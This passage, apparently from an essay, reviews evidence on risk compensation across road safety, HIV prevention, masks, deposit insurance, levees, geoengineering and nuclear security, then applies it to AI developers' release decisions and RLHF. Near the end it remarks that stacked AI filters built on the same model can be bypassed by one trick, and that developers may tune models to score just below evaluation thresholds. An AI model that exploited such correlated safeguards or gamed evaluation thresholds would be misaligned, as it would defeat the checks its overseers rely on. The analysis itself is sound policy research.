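The Munich trial, which Aschenbrenner and Biehl designed to test Wilde's theory, is the best evidence for it. The theory predicted that anti-lock brakes would not reduce accidents, and they didn't. The results of a 1994 driving-simulator experiment also fit the theory. Higher speed limits and lower fines made people drive faster without having more accidents, while a higher penalty for accidents reduced accidents without reducing speeds. Wilde also cited Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths fell sharply, apparently because nervous drivers took more care, and later returned to their earlier trend. The theory could explain this pattern, but so could people being careful while a task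 is unfamiliar and relaxing once they have learned it.

The seat belt laws are very hard to reconcile with the theory. Deaths inside cars fell and were still lower four or more years later. The states passed their laws in different years, so a defender could argue that the laws lowered people's target level of risk only if that drop happened in each state at about the time its own law took effect.

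Long-run trends also count against the theory. American road deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017. Deaths per mile could fall under a fixed risk target if people drove more, but LibreTexts finds the same trend in deaths per head. Wilde's supporters can say the target fell over these decades, but nobody measured it separately, so almost any trend would fit the theory.

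Risk compensation theory should hold most easily for racing drivers, because they have strong reasons to respond to added safety by taking more risk. They did crash more, but serious injuries still almost disappeared. The Munich result therefore looks like a case where the safety benefit was modest and drivers responded unusually strongly, rather than an example of a general law.

### Hedlund's four conditions

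Hedlund's conditions better explain why people respond to some safety measures and not others. People are likely to compensate when they can see the measure, it changes how the task feels, and they have both a motive and the freedom to behave differently.

Most drivers don't know that their car doors contain steel beams to protect them in a side impact, so they can't respond to the beams. Everyone knows about seat belts, but a belted driver has the same brakes and the same view of the road as before. Anti-lock brakes change what happens when the driver presses the pedal. Stability control acts only in a skid, and many drivers may never notice it. This could partly explain why it seems to have kept its benefits when anti-lock brakes did not. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn find this difference peculiar and say nobody has investigated it.

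The same brakes can produce different responses in different people. Munich's taxi drivers, who had a motive to hurry, seem to have compensated, while the ordinary drivers NHTSA studied showed no sign of it. Racing drivers have the strongest motive to hurry. The response also depends on how free drivers are to change their behaviour. A lorry driver whose vehicle has a speed limiter can't use better brakes to raise his top speed, although he can still follow too closely.

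This explanation came after the fact, and someone who knew the results could fit the conditions to almost any pattern. The conditions also don't predict the size of the response. A proper test would use them to predict the response to a new device before anyone had measured it. Peltzman found a near-complete offset among ordinary drivers, which fits the conditions poorly, though his study design was weak. In the other studies in the table, taxi drivers and racing drivers, who were driving for money, responded most clearly.

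| Study | Offset found | Strength of design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peltzman (1975), US car safety rules | About 100% | Weak: national trends and an unstable forecast |
| Crandall and Graham, same rules | Partial, much smaller than the direct benefit | Weak: national trends |
| Garbacz, same rules | Little or none | Weak: Peltzman's model with richer data |
| Cohen and Einav, seat belt laws | No significant rise in deaths outside cars; 46–73% if carelessness explains the whole shortfall | Fairly strong: states passed laws at different times |
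| Anderson and colleagues, seat belt laws | Mostly none outside cars, with a few exceptions | Fairly strong: same design, 22 more years |
| Aschenbrenner and Biehl, anti-lock brakes in taxis | About 100% of a modest forecast benefit | Strong on cause (random assignment), but a single group of taxi drivers |
| NHTSA, anti-lock brakes in ordinary use | None detected | Same drivers with and without, but only six cars and a month each |
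| af Wåhlberg and Dorn, stability control | Unknown; large benefits remain | Many studies, but poor at detecting adaptation |
| Pope and Tollison, NASCAR restraints | Small for drivers' injuries, despite more crashes | Moderate: one rule change in one sport |
| Esmaeilikia and colleagues, bicycle helmets | None in 18 of 23 studies | Mostly weak: only three studies compared the same riders with and without a helmet |

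## Evidence from medicine

Few of the road studies assigned the safer equipment at random. Medical researchers routinely assign treatments at random, often to thousands of people, and they can check what people say about their behaviour against laboratory tests. A man who has stopped using condoms is more likely to catch gonorrhoea, so testing for it can help detect changes in behaviour that men don't report on questionnaires. Critics of several medical measures also published predictions of risk compensation before the data came in, as a proper test of the theory requires.

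Randomised trials in Kenya, Uganda and South Africa found that male circumcision lowers a heterosexual man's risk of catching HIV by about 60%. Kalichman, Eaton and Pinkerton (2007), in *Circumcision for HIV Prevention*, warned that circumcised men might then use condoms less or have more partners, and that many men would probably want the operation for that reason. By the offset formula, circumcised men would have to take 2.5 times as much risk to cancel the whole benefit.

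*Risk Compensation Is Not Associated with Male Circumcision in Kisumu, Kenya* (Mattson, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) reports on detailed sexual histories taken from men in the Kenyan trial over twelve months. The circumcised men took no more risks than the others. *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* (Bershteyn, Mudimu and colleagues, 2022) describes a pooled analysis of trials and cohort studies that found no risk compensation for at least two years. Some other recent studies found possible signs of it. Researchers know much less about women, some of whom may use condoms less once they hear that circumcision protects men.

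### Trials in which people know they are protected

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. The early trials compared it with a placebo. Participants in such a trial don't know whether they are taking the real drug, so they have little reason to rely on it. A placebo trial therefore measures the drug's direct effect (f in the offset formula) but tends to suppress the change in behaviour (g).

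McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, avoided this problem by telling all participants whether they were getting PrEP. They randomly assigned 544 gay and bisexual men at 13 English clinics to start PrEP either immediately or after a year.

| Result | PrEP at once | PrEP after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New HIV infections per 100 men per year | 1.2 | 9.0 |
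| Receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners | 21% | 12% |
| At least one bacterial sexually transmitted infection | 57% | 50% |
| Average number of tests for such infections | 4.2 | 3.6 |

Some men with early access took more risks, but HIV infections were 86% lower in their group. That figure already includes the effect of any change in behaviour. The offset ratio was therefore at most 14%, even if the drug would have prevented every infection among men who behaved as before. If the true reduction was at the bottom of the trial's confidence interval, the limit rises to 36%. The ratio was probably far lower, because the three men in the early group who caught HIV don't seem to have been taking the drug at the time.

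The early group also had slightly more of the other infections, but the men in it were tested more. After adjusting for the number of tests, McCormack and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate increase, and only 406 men answered the one-year questionnaire about their behaviour.

Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, looked for risk compensation in a placebo trial by asking participants which group they thought they were in. People who believed they had the real drug were no more likely to start having receptive sex without a condom than people who believed they had the placebo, and they caught syphilis about as often. Those who believed they had the drug had reported more partners before the trial began (12.8 in three months, compared with 7.7), so a comparison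 of behaviour only during the trial could have mistaken this earlier difference for an effect of feeling protected. The trial is weaker evidence about routine use, because participants got counselling every month and nobody yet knew that the drug worked.

### Protection that people seek because they are taking risks

Outside trials, people choose when to start PrEP, which makes changes in their infection rates much harder to interpret. Von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Questioning risk compensation*, followed 1,326 PrEP users in and around Copenhagen. Their rate of chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis rose from 35 to 81 infections per 100 people per year after they started PrEP. Much of this reflected more frequent testing, and the increase shrank to 35% once the researchers adjusted for testing and age. The increase also began 10 to 20 weeks before people started PrEP. Von Schreeb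 and colleagues conclude that people seek PrEP when they are already taking more risks.

This probably explains some of the rise, but it doesn't rule out compensation. In Denmark, a recent infection is one way to qualify for PrEP, so infections would cluster before people started it even if nobody's habits had changed. When the researchers left out the six months before each person started, the adjusted increase was 91%. They think the true increase is between the two figures.

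AI developers may behave the same way, since a company that already plans to offer a model to millions of people has good reason to build a better filter first.

Mesner, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence*, avoided part of the testing problem by testing all 397 young Black and Hispanic men in their Los Angeles study every six months, whether or not they took PrEP. While on the drug, men had sex without a condom with on average 2.5 more partners over the next six months, but they didn't catch gonorrhoea or chlamydia significantly more often.

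Users of the drug also got more tests elsewhere, so doctors may have treated them before they could infect others. But the study might have missed infections that another clinic found and cured between study visits, so the real number of infections could be higher.

Condom use changed in different directions in routine programmes elsewhere. *Increased condom use among key populations using oral PrEP in Kenya* reports that the share of female sex workers who said they always used condoms rose from 69% to 87% in their first three months on the drug. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* reports that condom use fell at a Madrid clinic while the number of partners stayed about the same. The Kenyan participants reported their condom use to the staff who were advising them to use condoms, so those figures may be too high.

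### Face masks and COVID tests

The best-known evidence of compensation in the pandemic comes from phone location data. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) compared the two weeks before and after American states and counties ordered people to wear masks. After an order, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home. The study adjusted for case numbers, weather, the reopening of businesses and people's growing tiredness with staying in. Visits to restaurants rose most, though many may have been only to collect takeaways. In comparisons of neighbouring states, some pairs showed the opposite effect.

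Yan and colleagues could not tell whether the mask orders increased infections overall. They cite an estimate that a similar change in time at home cut swine flu cases by about 10% in 2009. If the same held for COVID, masks would have had to cut transmission by only about 10% to offset the extra outings. They think the figure for COVID was probably higher, because it spreads more easily than swine flu.

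Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against compensation. The review's finding conflicts less with the phone study than it seems to, because the review also covers handwashing, face-touching and how far apart people stand. Five of its ten natural experiments found that people went out more when a mask policy was in force, four found no change and one found that people stayed in more.

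Mask orders could plausibly affect outings in particular. An order makes going out actually safer because other people in shops wear masks, and people may also take it as official permission to go out.

Laboratory and field experiments on physical distance gave different results. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask than from someone without one. In five of six field experiments, they kept the same distance or more. The field results deserve more weight because most of the laboratory studies asked people to choose a distance on a screen, where nobody could infect them. One laboratory study also recorded the distance people would normally keep. They kept that distance from people in masks and stayed further away from people without them, so the difference came from extra caution around bare faces rather than carelessness around masks.

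COVID tests are a closer parallel to AI evaluations than masks. Millest and colleagues mention a survey at two American universities in which students who took part in testing went to more risky events, especially if they believed that testing lowered their risk. The explanation may instead be that sociable students had more tests. In a randomised trial of antibody tests, people didn't significantly change their precautions after getting a positive or negative result.

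### Changed behaviour and net harm

Most of these studies measure behaviour, but a fall in precautions does not necessarily mean a loss of safety. Holt, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variations in HIV Prevention Coverage*, analysed surveys of gay and bisexual men in Australia with casual partners. Between 2017 and 2021, the share who always used condoms fell from 30% to 17%, while the share who had some effective protection against HIV, including PrEP and successful treatment, rose from 70% to 75%.

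*Progress towards the UNAIDS 2030 HIV prevention target in New South Wales* (Keen, Nigro and colleagues, 2025) found that HIV diagnoses among gay and bisexual men in the state also fell, and by 2022 were 56% below their 2008–2012 average. The drop was 88% in the parts of inner Sydney where most of these men used PrEP. Better HIV treatment contributed, as did the pandemic, which reduced casual sex and testing. But diagnoses of recent infections in the whole population had already fallen from 151 to 92 a year by 2019, before the pandemic.

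The offset also depends on which harm one counts. PrEP does not prevent syphilis, so if its users have more sex without condoms, syphilis can rise even while HIV falls. Clinics therefore test users regularly for other infections. Similarly, if a developer released a model more widely because it had a filter that blocked only requests about biological weapons, the danger from those weapons might fall while fraud increased.

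Harmon, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *The Potential Impact of Preventive HIV Vaccines in China*, estimated the net effect of a hypothetical vaccine. In their middle scenario for Sichuan province, the vaccine halves both a person's chance of catching HIV and their chance of passing it on. It would prevent 23% of new infections between 2020 and 2030 (about 22,000), or 18% (about 17,000) with "100% risk compensation". The offset ratio is therefore only 22%, even in what they call the worst case.

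The two percentages differ because they measure different things. In the model, full compensation seems to mean that vaccinated people give up the safer habits they learned from prevention programmes. People who never changed their habits have nothing to give up, so the loss is greatest in the groups where those programmes worked best. The offset for Trammell's developers is likewise limited by how much restraint they have to give up. The vaccine model doesn't show how people would respond to an actual vaccine, and it would not account for anyone who became more reckless than before the programmes began.

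### The cost of fearing compensation

Compensation would offset 5,000 of the infections this vaccine prevents, but a health ministry that refused the vaccine for that reason would give up the other 17,000 as well. Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) argue in *Give PrEP a chance* that such fears have often got in the way of useful measures. People raised them about the contraceptive pill, syphilis treatment and needle exchanges before PrEP. The paper quotes a 2015 reply to a journal editorial that had asked why PrEP was taking so long. According to the reply, decision-makers still needed to know about people's own responsibility to use condoms and about a possible rise in other infections.

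In the PROUD trial, men who had to wait a year for HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) had 7.8 more HIV infections per 100 men than those offered it immediately. The trial's steering committee ended the wait early for this reason. The men who waited had about seven times the infection risk estimated nationally for gay and bisexual men at sexual health clinics, so a delay would have led to fewer additional infections per person in a wider group.

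It is much harder to show that fear of compensation caused the delay in offering PrEP. American regulators approved it in 2012, and Denmark did not offer it until 2018. But Molina himself had raised other doubts in *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis* (Molina, Pintado and colleagues, 2013), including whether the drug was worth its cost and whether people would keep taking it every day. Cost was a real obstacle. McCormack and colleagues cite an analysis which found that untargeted PrEP in Britain would be cost-effective only if the price halved.

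Nobody seems to have measured how much of the delay came from worries about behaviour. Even one month of delay from such worries would have meant six or seven extra infections for every 1,000 men like those in the trial.

Some American parents refuse the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer, because they think it will encourage their children to have sex, according to *HPV vaccination has not increased sexual activity or accelerated sexual debut* (Brouwer, Delinger and colleagues, 2019). The Cochrane review *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes* (2025) concludes, with moderate certainty, that the vaccine probably doesn't have this effect. Some of the underlying studies are very imprecise. One estimate for chlamydia is compatible with anything from a 94% fall to a nearly eightfold rise.

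The Dutch study *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls* found that girls vaccinated against HPV were less likely to use a condom with a steady partner, but had also had slightly fewer partners. The vaccinated and unvaccinated girls already differed in other ways, such as how many drank alcohol, so the vaccine may not explain either result. A large effect would be surprising, because few teenagers can have been avoiding sex for fear of a cancer that usually appears decades later.

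## Evidence from banking, flood protection and climate engineering

Banks, property developers and governments are more like AI companies than drivers are. A taxi driver with better brakes decides in seconds how closely to follow the car ahead, and he could be hurt if he misjudges it. A company deciding whether to release an AI model more widely has time to calculate and rivals to consider, and other people would bear much of the harm from a disaster. Banks, developers and governments also respond slowly, so some of the best evidence comes from records that span decades.

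### Deposit insurance

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any moment and lend the money out for years. If customers expect others to withdraw, each does best to withdraw first, and the resulting run can ruin a bank whose loans are sound. Deposit insurance removes the reason to run. In Diamond and Dybvig's standard 1983 model, this insurance costs nothing because the run never happens.

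*Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline* (Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt, 2024) points out that that model assumes banks hold only riskless assets. A real bank can make riskier loans, and its insured depositors have little reason to ask about them or demand higher interest. The bank's owners keep the profit if the loans do well, while the insurance fund bears much of the loss if they don't.

*Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) tests this theory using the deposit insurance laws that eight American states passed between 1907 and 1917. These laws allow an unusually good test because national banks, which had federal charters, could not join the state schemes, so insured and uninsured banks competed in the same places. The paper compares how insured banks changed once a scheme began with changes at national banks in the same states and at uninsured banks in neighbouring states. Its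 data cover about 11,000 banks from 1900 to 1920.

Insurance raised a bank's deposits by about 31% and its loans by about 25%. As a share of assets, it lowered the bank's cash by 3.5 percentage points and its capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything) by 2.6 points. National banks in the insured states lost about 14% of their deposits and became more cautious, holding more cash and capital. Depositors had previously moved money away from banks with little capital or many foreclosed properties, but once insured, they almost ignored these warning signs.

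A general boom in the insured states is an unlikely explanation. Nebraska and South Dakota passed laws in 1909 that had no effect until the states passed further laws years later. Deposits shifted towards state banks only when the insurance schemes were running.

Most of the extra risk-taking came during the First World War, when crop prices almost doubled. Insured banks expanded most in counties whose crops had gained most in value. Calomiris and Jaremski found that before the war, insurance had lowered cash reserves by just 0.4 points. Prices collapsed after 1920, every state scheme failed, and depositors lost money in all of those states except Texas.

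Someone who studied these banks in 1913 could reasonably have concluded that the offset was small. The banks already had distorted incentives, but they had few attractive risks to take at the time. How an AI developer responds to safeguards on today's models may be a similarly poor guide to what it will do when a riskier model could earn far more.

Kansas let banks choose whether to join its deposit insurance scheme, and its insured banks responded less than those in the compulsory schemes of Nebraska and South Dakota. The banks that stayed out had more capital to begin with, and the gap widened. By 1920, capital was 17% of assets at banks outside the scheme and 13% at those inside it. A voluntary scheme can therefore limit how far moral hazard spreads, but it leaves the fund with the riskier banks.

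### How much supervision helps

*Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache, 2000) studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking systems less stable. The effect was worse where institutions were weak, where the insurance covered more, and where governments had deregulated interest rates. According to Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt, the same research estimated that a banking crisis was five times as likely in countries that insured deposits up to four times annual income per head as in countries with a limit below one year's income per head.

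Countries often adopt deposit insurance because their banks are already in trouble, which could make the insurance look more harmful than it is. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache tried to correct for this by using adoption in neighbouring countries to predict adoption in each country. But neighbours can also share a crisis, so the correction is imperfect.

*How does deposit insurance affect bank risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2014) examined 4,109 banks in 96 countries before and during the 2008 financial crisis. The researchers used each country's 2003 level of insurance, so emergency guarantees during the crisis could not affect the comparison. Their main measure was the z-score, roughly the number of standard deviations by which a bank's profits would have to fall to wipe out its capital. Banks in countries with generous insurance had z-scores about 38% lower than banks elsewhere from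 2004 to 2006, but about 25% higher from 2007 to 2009.

Insurance thus seems to have made banks more fragile in good years and protected them in bad ones. Anginer and colleagues conclude that it was harmful overall because the added fragility outweighed the protection. That conclusion weights calm and crisis years equally, although a weak bank does most damage in a crisis. Suljić Nikolaj (2026), in *Deposit Insurance System under Different Financial Conditions*, also found that the effect depends on the phase of the economic cycle.

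The same team tested whether supervision helps, using a 14-point index of regulators' powers, such as replacing a bank's managers. This time they measured the average fall in a bank's shares on the market's worst days. Before the crisis, generous insurance increased this loss by 0.6 percentage points where supervisors were weak and by 0.14 points where they were strong. The second estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the first. Still, the pattern agrees with the earlier study of 61 countries, and historians also blame light supervision for part of the losses in the American states.

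Regulators have other ways to limit the response. They can leave large deposits uninsured, so that some customers still have a reason to watch the bank. They can also charge riskier banks higher premiums, as four countries did in 1997 and 55 did by 2016. However, a bank can take on new risks after the regulator has set its premium.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 is a warning against relying on customers to monitor a bank's risks. Most of its clients were companies with deposits above the insured $250,000, so they had a strong reason to check its finances. They rushed to withdraw their money over two days, but the bank was already insolvent. The government then protected all their deposits, which gives large depositors at other banks less reason to be careful.

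Banks also appear to respond less when they have little caution left to give up. *Deposit insurance adoption and bank risk-taking* (2013) found that banks' capital ratios fell by about 15% after a country adopted deposit insurance, but that large banks and those that had already borrowed heavily did not respond. These unresponsive banks resemble the careless firms at the performance boundary in the two-firm race. Removing protection can also make banks more cautious. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt describe a study of German savings banks that lost their government guarantees after a lawsuit in 2001 and then cut off credit to their riskiest borrowers.

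Not every study finds that insurance makes banks riskier. Research on American credit unions found no increase in risk-taking, and a study of Canadian banks and trust companies found that overall risk fell. Reviewers also disagree about what Alston, Grove and Wheelock found. Calomiris and Jaremski cite their work as evidence of more rural failures in the insured states, while Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt list it among the studies that found no increase. There is a strong case that insured banks take substantially more risk, but it is less certain that this usually outweighs the protection.

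### Levees and the buildings behind them

The geographer Gilbert White argued in his 1942 dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, that flood defences can increase the damage from floods. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so the land behind it looks safe and people build there. When a larger flood comes over the top, or the levee breaks, there is more to destroy. White wrote that "flood losses are largely acts of man" (quoted in the Natural Hazards Center's biography of him). He wanted governments to restrict building on floodplains and make buildings more resistant to water, according to Reuss (1993), in *Water Resources People and Issues*.

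White and five colleagues later studied American cities. Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks* summarises their finding that average annual flood losses kept rising after 1936, despite $4 billion of spending on protection over 21 years. Some developers started building before work on the defences had begun. But rising losses don't prove that the defences backfired, because population and property values were also growing, and losses might have risen even faster without the spending.

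Recent studies compare protected land with similar land elsewhere. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) found that new levees increased the rate of house building by more than 50%, an effect that lasted for decades but gradually weakened. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined records of thousands of American levees with about 70 years of land-use data. After a levee went up, urban growth accelerated more on the protected floodplain than in the surrounding county. Growth slowed in some counties, and the researchers think regulation may gradually have reversed the overall effect.

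Suppose the number of houses on a floodplain would have grown by 2% a year, and a levee raises this to 3%. The growth rate is 50% higher, but after 30 years there are 34% more houses than there would have been without the levee, so g in the offset formula is 1.34.

| Share of average flood damage the levee prevents | Offset ratio after 30 years |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 25% | 102% |

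So the building boom cancels the benefit only if the levee was preventing about a quarter of the damage or less. The table treats all houses as equally vulnerable, so it understates the offset if the new ones stand on the lowest land. It also covers only average annual damage. A levee that prevents 90% of that damage can still make the worst flood more destructive, because it fails to stop that flood and more houses now stand behind it.

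The Sny levee system on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million of damage a year, mostly to farms, according to a study described by UC Davis. That average hides the fact that up to a third of the homes behind the levees face a higher risk than they would without them, because a levee failure is so catastrophic. This is true even if residents don't change their behavior. In the offset formula, f is negative for those homes.

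Flood maps are more like AI evaluations than AI safeguards, because they estimate risk without directly reducing it. In the United States, the official high-risk zone is land with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. Researchers at NC State compared maps from more than 2,300 counties with development patterns and concluded that the maps push building to just outside the zone's boundary. As much as 24% of all development is within 250 metres of that boundary. Cities have always grown near rivers, so this figure alone doesn't show that the maps are responsible. They could plausibly be, because the rules treat land just outside the zone as safe even though it is almost as likely to flood as land just inside. A developer whose safety framework requires expensive safeguards above a certain test score has a similar reason to build models that score just below it.

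### Research on cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes warming. Many people worry that research on it will lead governments to cut emissions less. Nobody has deployed the technology on a meaningful scale, so any weakening of efforts to cut emissions today would be a response to the research alone.

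The danger of responding so early depends on how likely the technology is to work. Suppose climate change will do 100 units of damage under a country's present plans, and geoengineering would halve this if it worked. Suppose also that research leads the country to relax its plans, which raises the damage to 120, or 60 with geoengineering. If the technology has a 50% chance of working, expected damage is 90 instead of the 75 it would have been under the original plans, so the offset ratio is 60%. If the chance is only 20%, expected damage is 108 instead of 90, and the ratio is 180%.

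Politicians have made the argument that critics fear. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposed a climate bill and presented geoengineering as a far cheaper alternative. But he opposed the bill for other reasons too, and might have opposed it even if nobody had ever studied geoengineering.

*A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation concern* (Reynolds, 2014) argued that the concern does not justify restricting research. Reynolds found the evidence for risk compensation in other fields inconclusive, and the little evidence on climate engineering suggested that people might respond to it by supporting more emission cuts. He added that somewhat smaller cuts could be sensible if climate engineering worked, since cutting emissions is expensive. Governments pay for adaptation to climate change, such as sea walls,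 even though it could weaken emission cuts in the same way.

The point about sensible substitution is reasonable, and it matches what Crandall and Graham said about faster driving in safer cars, but it is weaker when the people who save money are not the people who bear the risk. If a government relaxes its climate policy today and the technology it relied on fails, people decades from now will bear the consequences.

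Experiments on the public have mostly not found that learning about geoengineering makes people less willing to cut emissions. *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science* (Fairbrother, 2016) reports that after a short introduction to solar geoengineering, most people in a representative sample of Britons were as willing as before to pay taxes on polluting energy. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2016), more than 650 Germans could spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had learned about geoengineering spent more than those who hadn't, apparently because the idea alarmed them.

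The most demanding test is *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024), a preregistered experiment with 2,284 Americans. It measured donations to climate charities, clicks on petitions and stated support for a carbon tax. Information about geoengineering made no significant difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a sizeable effect.

Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of geoengineering affects support for climate change mitigation*, found that Americans worried less about climate change and supported emission cuts less after reading that geoengineering was a major solution. Support was less likely to fall when the text called geoengineering a small part of the solution. AI researchers therefore have a reason to describe partial safeguards carefully, even if most readers would not overreact.

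Expecting moral hazard can do harm even when it doesn't occur. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had groups of players try to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player in each group decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to ordinary prevention. The contributors kept contributing when geoengineering was used, but the deciding players expected them to stop, so they often rejected geoengineering when it would have left everyone better off.

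All these experiments test individuals, most of whom had just read a few paragraphs about an unfamiliar idea. Climate policy also depends on ministries and on companies that profit from fossil fuels and would welcome a reason for delay. Moreno-Cruz (2015), in *Mitigation and the geoengineering threat*, modelled two countries and found that geoengineering could lead them to cut emissions too little if they were alike. If they were different enough, it could lead to too much cutting, because one country would cut emissions to discourage the other from using the technology. The evidence about voters is therefore fairly reassuring, but there is little evidence about how governments would respond, which matters more.

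### Extra guards at nuclear sites

After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans wanted more guards at nuclear plants. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) argued that more guards could make the plants less secure. A backup works well if it fails independently of what it backs up. If one guard misses 10% of intruders and a second independently misses 10%, together they miss 1%.

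But each new guard is also a potential insider. If 1% of guards would help a thief, going from five guards to ten raises the chance of having at least one such guard from 4.9% to 9.6%. Guards may also relax because they assume somebody else is watching. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. Guards heard them hammering on a building and took them for maintenance workers.

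Sagan's remaining mechanism, overcompensation, is risk compensation by an organisation. Managers who believe that a backup has made a system safer may run it faster or in more dangerous conditions. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 fits this description. Engineers had warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals in its booster rockets from working. The manufacturer's managers still approved the launch, arguing in part that a second seal would hold if the first failed. The cold affected both seals, and seven astronauts died.

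Challenger was also behind schedule, and NASA might have launched it even without a second seal. Sagan convincingly explains how redundancy can fail but doesn't estimate how often it does. His argument applies most directly to AI companies that combine several safeguards and multiply their failure rates as if the safeguards failed independently. If two filters use the same underlying model, one trick may get past both.

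### Size and timing of the response

The table uses the offset ratio where the evidence allows it. None of these studies measured the ratio directly, so the sizes are rough judgements.

| Case | Size of offset | Time lag | What kept it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deposit insurance in American states | Small before 1914, probably above 100% by the 1920s | Deposits moved almost at once; heavy losses came about a decade later | Voluntary membership; few tempting risks before the war |
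| Deposit insurance across countries | Perhaps above 100% in calm years; a net benefit in the 2008 crisis | Builds up in good years | Strong supervision, limits on cover and possibly risk-based premiums |
| Levees | A few per cent if the levee prevents most damage, over 100% if it prevents little | Building can start before the levee does and continues for decades | Limits on building, in some places |
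| Solar geoengineering research | About zero among the public; unknown for governments | Unknown | Alarm about the technology; modest descriptions of it |
| Redundancy at hazardous sites | Nobody has measured it | Can be immediate | Backups that fail independently |

The size of the response seems to depend more on what the decision-maker can gain than on whether it is a person or an organisation. Insured banks took large risks when crop prices made those risks look profitable, but they responded less where supervisors could stop them. People in the geoengineering experiments could keep at most a little more money by caring less about the climate. AI developers resemble the banks more, because a stronger model or a wider release can bring in a lot of money and customers can easily switch to a rival.

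Short studies can easily miss the response because it may be delayed. Calomiris and Jaremski discuss an earlier study of state deposit insurance that compared the same banks one year before and one year after a scheme began, and found growth in deposits but no change in risk. Calomiris and Jaremski followed banks for longer and found that the effects on lending and capital increased with each two-year period. With floods, a change can take even longer to appear. *The Long Run Environmental Consequences of Land Development* found no statistically significant link between new development and flood insurance claims over periods of up to eight years, but a growing one after that.

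AI developers can change their release plans within weeks, so their behaviour may shift much faster than a town grows behind flood defences. The losses could still take years to appear if the main danger is a rare disaster. In banking and flood protection, there were visible warning signs long before the losses, as banks held less capital and people built new houses on low ground. The nearest equivalents for AI are how many people can use a model's most dangerous abilities, and which existing precautions the developer drops after adopting a new one.

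## What AI developers did when safeguards improved

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model because of its hacking ability, built better safeguards and then released it. Risk compensation predicts this sequence, but it would look the same if the companies had already chosen a release date and finished the safeguards in time. The two explanations differ on what would have happened if the safeguards had failed their tests, which nobody can observe. The best clues are what the companies promised beforehand, how they reacted when something went wrong, and what else was changing at the time.

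### Human feedback and the first chatbots

An older suggestion is that safety research helped start the chatbot boom. Models trained only to predict text can be rude and unpredictable. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of release because it was posting racist messages. Safety researchers later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models politer and more willing to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and competitors rushed to release their own chatbots. On this account, OpenAI opened its chatbot to the public because the technique had made each conversation less likely to go wrong.

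But OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, an earlier model trained without human feedback, since 2020. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021 and made versions trained with human feedback the default only in January 2022. So it was willing to offer a strong model widely without human feedback. The technique may have mattered more for a free chatbot aimed at the general public, because one offensive answer could end up in the news.

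Training with human feedback also made models much more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The trained models also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. A chatbot that does what people ask is worth releasing even if it's no safer than before. Much of the technique's influence on ChatGPT therefore probably came from increased capability rather than risk compensation.

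Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that it wasn't very important commercially at the time because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. If he is right, popular chatbots would have arrived only a little later without RLHF.

Anthropic had also trained a chatbot with human feedback, but it waited for rivals to release theirs first. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says the company began to deploy Claude once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. Meta released Galactica, a science model trained without human feedback, two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew the public demo after three days of criticism. Human feedback may have helped a chatbot stay public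 past its first week, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to launch one.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

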